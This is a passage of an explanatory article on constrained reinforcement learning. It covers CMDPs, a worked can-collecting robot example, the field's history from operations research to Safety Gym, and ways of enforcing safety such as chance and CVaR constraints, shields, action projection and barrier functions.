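# Constrained reinforcement learning for safety and for task specification

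## What is constrained reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. A program, called the agent, acts in an environment, receives a number called the reward after each action, and gradually changes its behaviour to collect more reward. Constrained reinforcement learning adds at least one other number, called a cost, and limits how much of it the agent may accumulate on average. The aim of training is then to find the behaviour that earns the most reward within that limit. Researchers have mostly used the method to keep robots and other automated systems from doing damage. But the cost doesn't have to measure damage, and some researchers now use the method to describe ordinary good behaviour.

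### States, policies and return

The usual model is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that those probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to include everything about the past that affects what happens next.

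Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* (2018) gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, either high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go home and recharge. Searching finds the most cans but drains the battery, and if the battery runs out, someone has to rescue the robot. The robot's reward is +1 for each can and −3 for each rescue.

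A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions: for each state, it gives the probability of each action. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, meaning one run of the task from start to finish. Many tasks have no natural finish, and then the sum could grow without end, so the usual definition discounts later rewards by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With γ at 0.99, a can the robot picks up a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37 as much as one it picks up now. Because both the environment and the policy may involve chance, the goal is to maximise the expected return, which is the average return over all the ways an episode could go.

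Some numbers make the robot easier to follow. Leave out waiting, and suppose that a successful search brings in two cans. Suppose also that a search on a high battery has an even chance of leaving it low, and that a search on a low battery has an even chance of running it flat, in which case the robot finds nothing on that step and starts the next one rescued and fully charged. The only choice left is how often to search when the battery is low. Over a long run, without discounting, three policies compare like this:

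| Searches on a low battery | Time on high battery, searching | Time on low battery, searching | Time on low battery, recharging | Cans per step | Rescues per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 67% | 0% | 33% | 1.33 | 0 |
| Half the time | 60% | 20% | 20% | 1.40 | 0.10 |
| Always | 50% | 50% | 0% | 1.50 | 0.25 |

The three columns of percentages are the policy's occupancy measure: the share of time it spends in each pair of state and action. With discounting, early steps weigh more. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard formula,

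ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) Σₜ γᵗ Pr(sₜ = s, aₜ = a),

where the factor (1 − γ) only makes the shares add up to one.

The occupancy measure is useful because it lets us compute the average of any quantity that depends on the state and the action as a weighted sum. To find the cans per step in the middle row, we multiply 60% by two cans and 20% by one can (half of those searches fail), then add the results to get 1.4. We can compute rescues the same way. In general, for a given starting distribution, the expected discounted sum of any such quantity is linear in the occupancy measure (Szepesvári, 2020, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*).

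### Adding limits

A constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP, is an MDP with one or more costs C₁ to C_K, each with its own limit d₁ to d_K. Write J_R(π) for the expected return of a policy π, and J_Ck(π) for the expected total of the k-th cost, counted in the same way as the return. The problem is then to

maximise J_R(π), subject to J_Ck(π) ≤ d_k for k = 1 to K.

A policy is feasible if it meets all of these constraints, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest expected return. An ordinary MDP is a CMDP with no constraints. In *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 paper from OpenAI, Ray, Achiam and Amodei describe the CMDP as the de facto standard for specifying which policies are acceptable, and note that a human chooses the numerical limits.

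The textbook's penalty of −3 per rescue can be put in this form by removing it from the reward, giving each rescue a cost of 1, and setting the limit at one rescue in ten steps. Every policy that searches on a low battery at most half the time is then feasible, and the best of these searches exactly half the time and collects 1.4 cans a step. Some problems have no feasible policy. If the office manager also requires 1.45 cans a step, no policy meets both demands, so training cannot succeed. Szepesvári therefore treats whether a feasible policy exists as a separate problem.

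The best policy in this example uses its whole allowance of rescues. *Boundary-Seeking Policy Gradient* proves, for a single cost, that whenever every reward-maximising policy would break the limit, the best feasible policy lands exactly on it. Suppose the best feasible policy had a cost below the limit. Mixing a little of an unconstrained optimum's occupancy measure into its own would raise the return and the cost in proportion to the amount mixed in. A small enough amount would raise the return while keeping the cost within the limit, so the original policy could not have been the best. A designer who sets a limit of 10% should therefore expect to get 10%, rather than something well below it, if every reward-maximising policy would exceed the limit and training finds the best feasible policy.

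A "cost" here can be any quantity that somebody wants to keep within bounds, even if it poses little danger. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) cites an old engineering example in which the cost is delay. A radio transmitter should use as little power as possible while keeping the average delay under a bound.

The constraint normally applies to the expected cost, which is an average over episodes, so individual episodes may far exceed the limit. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, give a simple example with a limit of 25. The cost is zero in 90% of episodes and 100 in the other 10%. The average is 10, so the policy is feasible, although one episode in ten incurs four times the limit. They found the same pattern on a simulated navigation task with the same limit. Policies trained with one standard algorithm had an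 average cost of 19, but the worst tenth of their episodes averaged 139.

A second gap arises within an episode because the usual constraint limits expected cost only from the starting state, as *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) points out. A robot's expected number of collisions may be low when it sets out but high once it reaches a narrow passage full of people. The standard constraint permits this as long as such passages are rare enough, or collisions on the rest of the trip few enough, to keep the average within the limit. Other constraints are stricter, such as a limit on the average cost of the worst episodes, but most of the literature uses "CMDP" to mean the expected-cost version.

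### Fixing the fine or fixing the collision rate

Setting a limit on cost lets a designer choose the outcome and leaves the algorithm to work out the trade-off between reward and cost. If the designer instead subtracted the cost from the reward and maximised the difference, they would have to choose the trade-off themselves. OpenAI illustrated this in the announcement of its benchmark, *Safety Gym* (2019), with a self-driving car that earns money for every trip it completes and pays a fine for every collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine before training and never changes it. If the pay per trip is high enough, the car may do best by driving recklessly and paying the fines. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer sets an acceptable collision rate, and training adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate, raising it when there are too many collisions.

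The penalty for violating a constraint can have a fixed weight or one that adjusts itself. The self-adjusting weight is called a Lagrange multiplier. It rises while the agent violates the constraint and falls when the agent satisfies it with room to spare.

The can-collecting robot shows a problem with a fixed penalty, which is that the designer can't tell from the penalty alone how many rescues to expect. At Sutton and Barto's penalty of three cans per rescue, the best policy in the table never searches on a low battery. At half a can per rescue, the best policy always does, and somebody has to fetch the robot every fourth step. Ray and colleagues object more generally that there is no formula, which a designer could check before training, for converting a desired level of safety into the right penalty. If the penalty is too small, the agent is unsafe, and if it is too large, the agent may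 learn nothing.

*Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) argues that constraints also improve accountability. A limit is stated in the units of what it limits, such as collisions per thousand trips, so anyone can check whether the trained system meets it. Raising the limit is a visible decision to accept more collisions. Lowering a penalty weight also allows more collisions, but it can look like routine tuning.

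The two formulations also differ in how they value avoiding further collisions. Under a fixed fine, every collision avoided is worth the same to the agent, however few remain, whereas under a limit, avoiding more than the required rate demands is worth nothing. Ray and colleagues count this in favour of constraints, arguing that safety requirements usually have a saturation point, past which reducing unsafe behaviour further no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. That seems right for a robot entering a marked zone on the floor. It is less obviously right for car crashes, since most people would want fewer even after the car has met its target, and a designer who agrees has to choose a stricter limit.

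### Two uses of the same mathematics

Most work on constrained reinforcement learning has used constraints only to mark harm that the agent should avoid. Ray and colleagues recommend using the reward to specify a task's "do"s and constraints to specify its "don't"s. They note that a cost for striking a person stays relevant whatever the robot is building, whereas a reward for assembling one product may be useless for the next. The agent can also cause harm while it is learning. OpenAI gives the example of a factory arm that flails at random near people at the start of training because it has not yet learned anything. Safe exploration is the problem of keeping within the limits during learning as well as afterward.

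The other use of constraints is to specify how the designer wants an ordinary task done. *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Roy, Girgis and colleagues, 2022) made the case for this use, based on work on video-game characters at Ubisoft. In one of its tasks, a character has to reach a goal, and on the way it should look at a visible marker 90% of the time, keep off forbidden terrain 99% of the time and avoid running out of energy 99% of the time. Each requirement becomes an indicator cost, which is 1 on any step when a named behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, so its average is the rate of that behaviour. For the marker, the cost is 1 whenever the character looks elsewhere, and the limit is 10%. The limit describes how the designer would like the character to behave and isn't a safety requirement, since looking away harms nobody.

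Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues (2025) went further in *Constraints as Rewards*, training a six-legged, wheeled Sony robot to stand up using constraints alone, with no reward. Some constraints describe the task, such as the requirement that each knee be within a millimetre of its target position at the final moment. Others protect the robot, such as a ban on its body hitting the floor. One list of constraints can therefore cover both the task and safety, and the training algorithm handles every item on it in the same way.

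Safety and task specification place different demands on constrained reinforcement learning. When a violation means an injury, the limit has to hold during training and in the worst episodes, which a limit on the average does not guarantee. A game designer working in a simulator can ignore violations during training, and may only want to limit the average rate. Good results in one use are therefore weak evidence of how well a method will work in the other.

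## How did constraints become the standard form of safe reinforcement learning?

Engineers were using constrained Markov decision processes decades before anyone trained a neural network with one. The model comes from operations research, the mathematical study of how to run things like factories, road networks and telephone systems. Its early users wanted machines that rarely failed, roads in decent repair and messages that arrived on time. Reinforcement learning researchers adopted it later, mostly for safety.

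### Machines, roads and networks

One early problem was when to replace a machine that wears out. In *Optimal Replacement and Maintenance Under Markovian Deterioration with Probability Bounds on Failure*, Derman (1963) considered an engineer who inspects a system at intervals, classifies its condition, and decides whether to maintain or replace it. Derman looked for the rule that maximizes the expected time between replacements while keeping the probability of having to replace the system from certain undesirable states below set limits. Kolesar, in *Randomized Replacement Rules which Maximize the Expected Cycle Length of Equipment*, studied equipment that deteriorates with age, with a bound on the probability that it fails in service. The best rule for that problem is to replace the equipment once its wear reaches a certain point, with a random choice at the borderline.

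An engineer may not know what a failure costs, but can still bound the hazard. Beja (1969) made this case in *Probability Bounds in Replacement Policies for Markov Systems*, assuming only that a failure costs orders of magnitude more than a replacement. Each time the engineer decides to keep the machine running, the average hazard over the time it has left must stay within the bound. Beja then worked backwards from the solution to find the range of failure costs for which ordinary cost minimisation would choose the same policy, and concluded that the two approaches were essentially equivalent. But the engineer can find those costs only by solving the constrained problem first. Ray and colleagues made much the same complaint about fixed penalties fifty years later.

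*Constrained Markov Decision Chains* (Derman and Veinott, 1972) gave a more general algorithm for minimising a long-run average cost subject to linear constraints on how often the system is in each state and takes each action. Earlier methods had required the system to settle into a single recurring group of states under any fixed rule without random choices. The new algorithm removed that restriction.

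Because the conditions are linear, the problem is a linear program: a search for the best values of some unknowns subject to linear equations and inequalities, for which reliable methods have long existed. The can-collecting robot is small enough to solve by hand. Let x be the share of time it spends searching on a high battery, y the share searching on a low battery, and z the share recharging. With a limit of one rescue in ten steps, the problem is to

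maximise 2x + y, subject to x + y + z = 1, ½x = ½y + z, ½y ≤ 0.1, and x, y, z ≥ 0.

The equation in the middle requires the robot to leave the high-battery state as often as it returns to it. The two equations give x = (2 − y)/3, so the robot collects 4/3 + y/3 cans per step. That number rises with y, so the best choice is the largest y that the rescue limit allows, which is 0.2 and gives 1.4 cans per step. Since z is then also 0.2, the robot should search on half of the steps it spends with a low battery, which agrees with the table in the previous section.

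This method works only if the transition probabilities are already known and the program can include a separate variable for every state-action pair, conditions that highway engineers could meet.

*A Statewide Pavement Management System* (Golabi, Kulkarni and Way, 1982) described a Markov model for choosing maintenance policies for each mile of Arizona's 7,400-mile highway network. The system minimised cost while keeping the roads at specified standards (Wang and Zaniewski, *20/30 Hindsight*, 1996). In fiscal 1980–81, its first year of use, it saved $14 million, almost a third of the state's road preservation budget, and Golabi and colleagues forecast another $101 million in savings over the next four years.

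A limit on an average suits a problem like this. If a state has thousands of miles of road that wear out more or less independently, the share in poor condition in any year will be close to its expected value. Even a random policy is easy to carry out. To resurface worn road "with probability 0.3", the department resurfaces 30% of it. There is no such averaging when a single robot works beside a single person.

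Many other uses were in communication networks. Telephone calls had all needed the same quality of service, but newer networks carried voice, video and data together, and each tolerated different amounts of delay and loss. Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes how Asynchronous Transfer Mode (ATM) networks handled this. A user could make a contract under which the network guaranteed bounds on delay, variation in delay, lost data and throughput, as long as the user kept to agreed limits on how much to send. The Internet offered only best-effort service, which got worse as more people used it.

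Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* drew the theory together, and researchers still cite it. It considers a single controller with several objectives, such as low delay, few losses and high throughput. The controller minimises one cost while keeping the others within limits. Szepesvári, in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, calls the book a classic and credits it with several of the basic theorems. One is that the best policy can choose actions based only on the present state, though it may have to choose at random.

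Engineers used constraints both to specify ordinary performance and to keep people safe before constrained reinforcement learning existed, and they did not move neatly from the first use to the second. Derman's 1963 problem was about limiting failure, although a machine's failure need not injure anyone. Golabi (1983), in *A Markov Decision Modeling Approach to a Multi-Objective Maintenance Problem*, listed public safety, comfort and protecting the state's investment as aims of the road system. Mathematically, these aims take the same form, because each becomes a condition on how often the system is in certain states. The telephone engineer's limit on delay is a closer precursor to a game designer's limit on looking away from a marker than anything in the safety literature.

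### When constraints were one idea among many

An agent that learns by trial and error doesn't know the transition probabilities in advance. It has to act to discover them, and it may do damage in the process. Researchers proposed many ways to deal with this, and for a long time they didn't favor constraints over the others.

García and Fernández sorted the proposals in an influential survey of 2015. They separated methods that change what the agent tries to optimise from methods that change how it explores, for instance by giving it outside knowledge or advice. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, summarise how they divided the methods that change the objective:

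| Criterion | How it judges a policy | Early work cited |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | By the worst return that could occur | Heger, 1994 |
| Risk-sensitive | By a measure that also takes risk into account | Borkar, 2002 |
| Constrained | By expected return, among policies that meet the constraints | Geibel, 2006 |
| Other | By measures such as value-at-risk, a cutoff for bad outcomes | |

The criterion changes what the agent does. Suppose the can-collecting robot receives a penalty for each rescue. Under a worst-case criterion, it should never search on a low battery, because any such search might drain the battery, however small the chance. A risk-sensitive robot might accept a few such searches, depending on how heavily the designer weighs risk. Under the constrained criterion, the robot searches as often as the limit on rescues allows.

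Researchers also disagreed about what "safe" meant. Ray and colleagues list several definitions then in use. Hans and co-authors (2008) counted an agent as safe if it never entered a state that people had labeled unsafe. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) required that the agent always be able to return to where it had been, so that it could reverse any mistake. Gehring and Precup (2013) preferred agents that avoided highly variable outcomes. Others considered an agent safe if it acted in accordance with human preferences, or if its return never fell as it learned.

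*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) listed safe exploration among several practical research problems. The paper placed a question from robotics and control alongside broader worries about AI systems behaving in ways their designers didn't intend, but it didn't settle what form a solution should take.

### From tables to neural networks

By then, researchers had developed deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network represents the policy, so the agent can work from camera images or dozens of joint sensors. The linear programs of operations research don't work here because they need a separate unknown for each state, and a robot with continuous sensor readings has infinitely many states.

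Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) brought constraints to deep reinforcement learning in 2017. Its lead developer, Achiam, describes it in *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) as the first constrained deep reinforcement learning algorithm guaranteed to nearly satisfy the constraints at every update. The guarantee mattered because it covered all of training, not only the finished policy. Other constrained methods for neural networks followed within two years.

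The methods were difficult to compare. Ray and colleagues note that papers used different test environments and measures of success. Some researchers looked at graphs of expected cost during training and preferred the method with fewer or smaller spikes above the limit. Others counted how many times the agent entered an undesired state. In 2017, Leike and colleagues released a set of small grid worlds covering a range of AI safety problems, but only one was for safe exploration.

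### The proposal of 2019

In November 2019, Ray and colleagues proposed that the field adopt constrained reinforcement learning as its main formalism for safe exploration, and they supplied a set of test environments called Safety Gym. They said they favoured no particular algorithm. They wanted researchers to agree that safety requirements should be separate from the task reward and that constraints were the natural way to write them.

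Their argument starts with the prediction that training would move from simulators into the real world. Most successes of reinforcement learning had come from simulators, where an agent can fail without hurting anyone, but they expected simulators to prove inadequate for tasks that involve people or very complex systems. Safe exploration is much less urgent if this prediction is wrong.

Ray and colleagues next appealed to engineering practice, citing NASA's standards as an example. Safety engineers try to keep a system away from hazards, which are the circumstances that lead to harm. A requirement to stay away from something is already a constraint. Turning it into a penalty would bring back the problem of the self-driving car's fine, where the designer has to choose a trade-off instead of an outcome.

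They also objected that a fixed penalty, even one that eventually leads to a safe policy, may allow any amount of harm along the way because it doesn't require the agent to be safe during training. This is true, but it supports constraints less than it seems to, because a CMDP, as Ray and colleagues acknowledge, defines which policies are acceptable and does not by itself provide a way to stay among them while learning. That takes a suitable algorithm, which may fail. In their own tests, CPO kept to the limits much less well than simpler Lagrangian methods, despite its guarantee.

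Ray and colleagues also considered alternatives to constraints. Requiring every mistake to be reversible is a good rule of thumb for some robots, but it also forbids good actions that are irreversible. Measures of risk computed from a single reward don't separate performance from safety, as the designer needs to, because a low return may mean either that the agent did the job badly or that it did something dangerous. Multi-objective reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on several rewards at once, does separate them, and Ray and colleagues saw it as closely related to constrained reinforcement learning. However, it has no standard equivalent of a constraint's limit, which defines when the agent is safe enough.

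The most serious criticism that Ray and colleagues discussed came from AI safety researchers concerned with alignment, the problem of getting an agent to behave as its user intends. Designers often write rewards that look correct but lead to bad behaviour, and they can make the same mistake with costs. On this view, constraints only move the problem somewhere else. Ray and colleagues replied that constraints are compatible with the critics' preferred alternative, learning what people want from data, because a method that can learn a reward from human judgments can also learn a cost. They also conjectured that agents would learn safety requirements more easily, and carry them over to new tasks more reliably, if those requirements were separate from the reward. Their experiments only compared algorithms for keeping hand-written costs within limits, so they didn't test this.

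The reply is fair, but the main objection still stands, because a constraint can only enforce a rule that somebody has thought of and stated correctly.

A standard also needs a way to compare agents, and Ray and colleagues proposed one. Any agent that breaks its constraints ranks below every agent that satisfies them, whatever their returns. Among agents that satisfy them, one ranks above another if it does better on either return or cost rate and no worse on the other. The cost rate is the average cost per step over the whole of training, so harm done while learning counts against the agent. Ray and colleagues acknowledged that a training run that swings between very safe and very dangerous behaviour can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

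### How far the field followed

Ray and colleagues wrote that the CMDP was already the de facto standard, so their proposal doesn't fully explain its adoption. They added a shared set of tests and an argument for using the CMDP as the common language of safe exploration. Achiam repeated the proposal in 2021.

Some researchers took up CMDPs at this time mainly for reasons other than safety. In *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), Szepesvári noted the growing interest in CMDPs among reinforcement learning researchers and suggested that most problems are easiest to specify with several objectives. His examples include a self-driving car that must balance safety, efficiency and comfort, and a robot that must keep up its success rate while running cheaply and smoothly, which is similar to the trade-offs in Altman's network problems.

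By 2024, constraints in reinforcement learning were understood mainly as a way to make it safe. Wachi and colleagues describe the constrained criterion, once a single row in García and Fernández's classification, as a prevalent approach to safe reinforcement learning. Their survey covers only that criterion, so the number of papers it lists doesn't measure how much of the field uses it. But they also cite five other surveys of safe reinforcement learning, published between 2020 and 2023, and open-source libraries such as OmniSafe and SafePO that implement the standard constrained algorithms. Bista's general textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), treats safe reinforcement learning as a regular branch of the field and adds costs and constraints to the usual notation. This is weak evidence of what researchers do, but it suggests what newcomers are expected to know.

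The vocabulary changed. Altman wrote of costs such as delay, while Wachi and colleagues write of a "safety cost function", a "safety threshold" and a "safety constraint function". The formulas would work equally well for a limit on delay or discomfort, but a student who learned them in these terms would have little reason to think of that use.

Wachi and colleagues also explain why the limit on expected total cost became so popular, and their reason has more to do with convenience than with safety. Such a cost has the same mathematical form as the return, so a weighted sum of the two is another return, which existing algorithms can already maximise. The Lagrangian method depends on this. A limit on an average was a reasonable way to manage 7,400 miles of road, and it came with decades of theory, but neither is a reason to think it protects the person standing next to the robot.

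Researchers who wanted stronger protection wrote stricter constraints. Wachi and colleagues count seven common formulations, from a limit on the expected total to a requirement that the agent stay within its limit at every step with probability 1. The field has largely agreed to state safety as a constraint, but a "safe" policy may mean very different things in different papers.

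## Which kinds of safety can be required, and how are they enforced?

Suppose two delivery robots each do an average of 1 unit of damage per trip. The first scrapes a wall on every trip, doing 1 unit each time. The second crashes on one trip in 100, doing 100 units, and does no damage on the rest. If damage is the cost, any limit on expected cost that allows one policy also allows the other. Stricter requirements can allow one and rule out the other, and engineers have found ways to enforce some of them on every action, starting with the agent's first.

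### What a requirement can limit

C is the total cost of an episode, which here is one trip, and cₜ is the cost of step t. If each trip has 100 steps and damage builds up evenly over them, the scraping robot incurs a cost of 0.01 per step, and the crashing robot incurs 1 per step on its bad trips.

| Requirement | Example | Scraping robot | Crashing robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected total cost | E[C] ≤ 1 | Passes (1) | Passes (1) |
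| Probability of violation | P(C > 1) ≤ 0.5% | Passes (0%) | Fails (1%) |
| Conditional value at risk, worst 5% of trips | CVaR₅%(C) ≤ 2 | Passes (1) | Fails (20) |
| Total cost on every trip | P(C ≤ 1) = 1 | Passes | Fails |
| Cost at every step | P(cₜ ≤ 0.1) = 1 for every t | Passes (0.01) | Fails (up to 1) |

Limiting the average cost does give some protection. If costs are never negative, Markov's inequality implies that a policy with an average cost of 1 can incur a cost of 100 or more in at most 1% of episodes, which is exactly how often the crashing robot does so.

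A chance constraint limits the probability of a violation, regardless of its size. If the tolerance in the table were 5% instead of 0.5%, the crashing robot would pass, even if each crash had a cost of a million. A chance constraint can even favour the wrong robot. If the cost limit were also lowered to 0.5, the scraping robot would fail because it exceeds the limit on every trip, while the crashing robot would still pass.

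Conditional value at risk, or CVaR, is the average cost of the worst episodes, so size matters again. In the worst 5% of the crashing robot's trips, one trip in five costs 100 and the others cost nothing, which averages 20. For the worst 1% the figure is 100, and for all trips it is the ordinary average of 1. In general, for the worst share α,

CVaR_α(C) = minimum over z of { z + E[max(C − z, 0)] / α }.

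Papers don't all use the name in the same way. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) applies it to a limit on the expected excess over d, E[max(C − d, 0)] ≤ β. With d at 1, the expected excess is 0 for the scraping robot and 0.99 for the crashing one, so this version also distinguishes them, but its values have a different meaning.

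A limit at every step suits hazards such as excessive speed, and it can change over time, as speed limits do along a road. Whether it distinguishes the two robots depends on how their costs are spread across steps. If the scraping robot incurred its whole cost in one step, both robots would satisfy a limit of 1 per step. Some papers limit only the expected cost of each step, which both robots always satisfy here because each averages 0.01 per step.

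### How the requirements relate

Some safety requirements imply others. If each step in an unsafe state has a cost of 1, the expected total cost is the expected number of unsafe steps. This number is at least as large as the probability of entering an unsafe state, so keeping it at or below 0.01 also keeps the probability at or below 1%. Wachi and colleagues describe the limit on the expected number as a conservative approximation, because it rules out some acceptable policies. For example, a robot that enters an unsafe area in 1% of episodes and stays there for 50 steps each time meets the 1% limit on probability, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 0.5.

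Wachi and colleagues also show how to turn a limit on the total into a limit at every step. The agent keeps track of how much of its allowance remains, and no step may use more than that. With a limit of 25 and 20 already used, the next step may use at most 5. The agent's state therefore has to include the amount used so far. Jiang and colleagues give the example of an electric car that must never run out of energy before it reaches a charger. Its best route depends on how much energy it has already used. The car also has to look ahead, since it can stay within its allowance at every step and still end up where no charger is in range.

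*Polynomial-Time Approximability of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, 2025) lists "anytime" versions of these requirements, which apply to the running total of costs throughout the episode. They matter when some steps have a negative cost. For example, a van that recharges on the way may finish with an acceptable total even though its battery ran flat halfway.

Stricter requirements are usually harder to compute with. If a policy may choose actions at random, linear programming can find the best one under an expected-cost limit in polynomial time, so the running time grows manageably with the size of the problem. Under a chance constraint, or a limit on the total in every episode, the problem is NP-hard, and nobody knows an exact method that stays practical for all large cases. For problems with finitely many states and a fixed number of constraints, McMahan's algorithm avoids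 this difficulty by letting the policy exceed each limit by up to a small, chosen margin. It runs in polynomial time and finds a policy that earns at least as much reward as the best policy that stays within the limits.

Stricter constraints also tend to reduce reward, and designers don't always want them. For example, Roy and colleagues set a target for a video-game character to look at a marker 90% of the time. A rule that applies at every step can't express this target, because it could only require the character never to look away.

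For physical harm, the practical advantage of a limit at every step is that a safety filter can check each action against it before the agent acts, whereas a single action isn't enough to judge an average. The filter needs some prior knowledge to do this. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that no policy can be certified as safe without assumptions about how the environment behaves. The methods below differ mainly in what they assume.

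### Shields built from a formal rule

A shield is a safety filter that engineers originally derived from a rule written in formal logic. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall, 2026) credits Alshiekh and colleagues with bringing shields to reinforcement learning, for systems with separate, countable states. Engineers usually write the rule in linear temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always", "next" and "until" to ordinary logic. They might require that a battery never run flat, or that a robot not pass a doorway until a light turns green.

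Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) build a shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Software first converts the rule into a small automaton that reads the history so far and registers whether the agent has broken the rule. It combines this automaton with a model of the environment, then works backwards from the violations to compute the lowest probability of ever breaking the rule that the agent could achieve from each state. While the agent runs, the shield tracks a budget, the probability of violation that the rule still allows. It permits a choice only if the budget needed afterwards, averaged over the possible outcomes, is no more than what remains.

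Suppose a rule allows the can-collecting robot a 10% chance of ever running its battery flat. Searching on a low battery runs it flat half the time, so the shield can't let the robot search every time. It can let the robot search with probability 0.2, which uses the whole allowance (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1), and after that the robot must recharge whenever its battery is low. If the rule allowed no risk, the shield would remove searching from the robot's options whenever the battery was low.

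If the model is correct, every policy that the shield permits is safe from the start of training. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, under some conditions, an agent with the shield can perform as well, or nearly as well, as the best safe policy. Few engineers know the true transition probabilities, so the researchers estimate each one from samples, put an interval around it, and design the shield for the worst values within the intervals.

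The tests covered two versions each of three simulated tasks: media streaming, a grid world with bombs, and Pacman. They used between 10 and 20,000 samples per state-action pair, with intervals set so that all of them would contain the true values with 95% confidence. Shields that relied on the plain estimates often missed the required level of safety at small and moderate sample sizes, even when the agents earned high rewards. The interval-based shields met the requirement in the tests, but agents earned less reward when there were few samples. On a slippery version of Pacman, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the requirement.

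Each safety figure came from 15 evaluation episodes, averaged over three training runs, which is too few to distinguish a 1% violation rate from a 5% one. The proof is therefore better evidence of safety than the experiment. But the proof holds only if the samples also cover dangerous actions, so these must be collected in a simulator or taken from records of earlier runs. Like any constraint, a shield enforces only the rule as written.

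A shield can also guarantee part of the task itself, rather than only prevent harm, which brings it close to the use of constraints for task specification. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints* (Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray, 2026) uses a related language, signal temporal logic, for requirements such as recharging periodically or reaching a region by a deadline. In the paper's simulations, a filter enforces these requirements throughout learning.

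### Correcting a proposed action

Filters differ in what they do about an unsafe action. *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes three approaches. Imagine a robot that may approach a wall at no more than 2 metres per second, and whose policy proposes 5. With masking, the software works out the whole safe range beforehand, and the policy can choose only within it. With replacement, the filter substitutes a trusted action, such as stopping. With projection, it picks the safe action closest to the proposed one, here 2 metres per second:

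a_safe = the safe action a that minimises ‖a − a_proposed‖².

Researchers often call a component of the last kind a safety layer because it sits between the policy network and the robot's motors. Replacement is usually the easiest of the three to implement and performed best in a benchmark comparison that the Dyna-Q paper cites.

All three guarantee that no unsafe action reaches the environment, provided that the filter identifies unsafe actions correctly. This requires a conservative model, one that covers everything the real system might do. If the model leaves out wet floors, the filter will pass commands that make the robot skid. If the model covers too many possibilities, the filter will block useful actions, and in some states it may block every action.

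Correction also makes learning harder. Proposals of 3, 4 and 5 metres per second all become 2 and lead to the same result, so the agent gets no indication that 3 was the closest. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) calls this action aliasing. The paper finds that aliasing does more damage when the designer treats the filter as part of the policy than when the designer treats it as part of the environment. Penalising unsafe proposals reduces the problem. For shields in general, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises that the part of the agent that estimates future rewards should learn from the action the robot actually carried out.

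### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A filter that looks only one step ahead can act too late. A fast car one metre from a wall hasn't hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop. Control engineers deal with this by using a control barrier function, h, which is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge. The filter requires each action to satisfy

h(sₜ₊₁) ≥ (1 − α) h(sₜ), with α between 0 and 1.

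If h is the distance to a wall and α is 0.1, a slow robot 10 metres away may come at most 1 metre closer in the next step. At 1 metre away, it may come only 10 centimetres closer. For a heavy vehicle, h has to be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. A car at 10 metres per second that can brake at 5 metres per second squared needs 10 metres to stop, so it reaches the edge of its safe set 10 metres from the wall.

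A system that starts inside the safe set is guaranteed never to leave it, as long as the model is accurate and some available action always satisfies the condition. At each step, the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the permitted command closest to the proposed one. *CBF-RL* (2025) lists the drawbacks of running the filter on a deployed robot. It takes computing time at every step. It can never be removed, because the policy may not have learned to be safe without it. It may also block so much exploration that the agent never discovers efficient movements.

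*CBF-RL* uses a safety filter during training and adds rewards for safe behaviour. A humanoid robot trained this way climbed stairs safely with the filter switched off. This is evidence that a policy can learn to satisfy a constraint, but without the filter, the robot's safety is no longer guaranteed.

A Lyapunov function is an older tool whose value, like the energy of a pendulum with friction, never rises as the system runs. The system therefore can't leave the region where the value is at or below its starting level, so it stays safe if that whole region is safe. With a Lyapunov function, the system usually also moves toward a resting point, while a barrier function lets the agent move freely inside the safe set. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues note that a suitable Lyapunov function is hard to construct in practice, and that the guarantees of learning methods built on such functions depend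 on accurate estimates. Some of these methods also give weaker guarantees. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) describes one that meets its constraints only on average or once training has converged.

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability can compute the largest possible safe set directly, but Goodall notes that the computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 grid points per variable, two variables require 10,000 points and eleven require 10²².

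### Exploring outward from a safe start

An agent may know how it moves but not which places are safe. It can start in a small area known to be safe and extend that area as it takes measurements. Many such methods use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a quantity where it has not been measured and gives a margin of error that grows with distance from the measurements.

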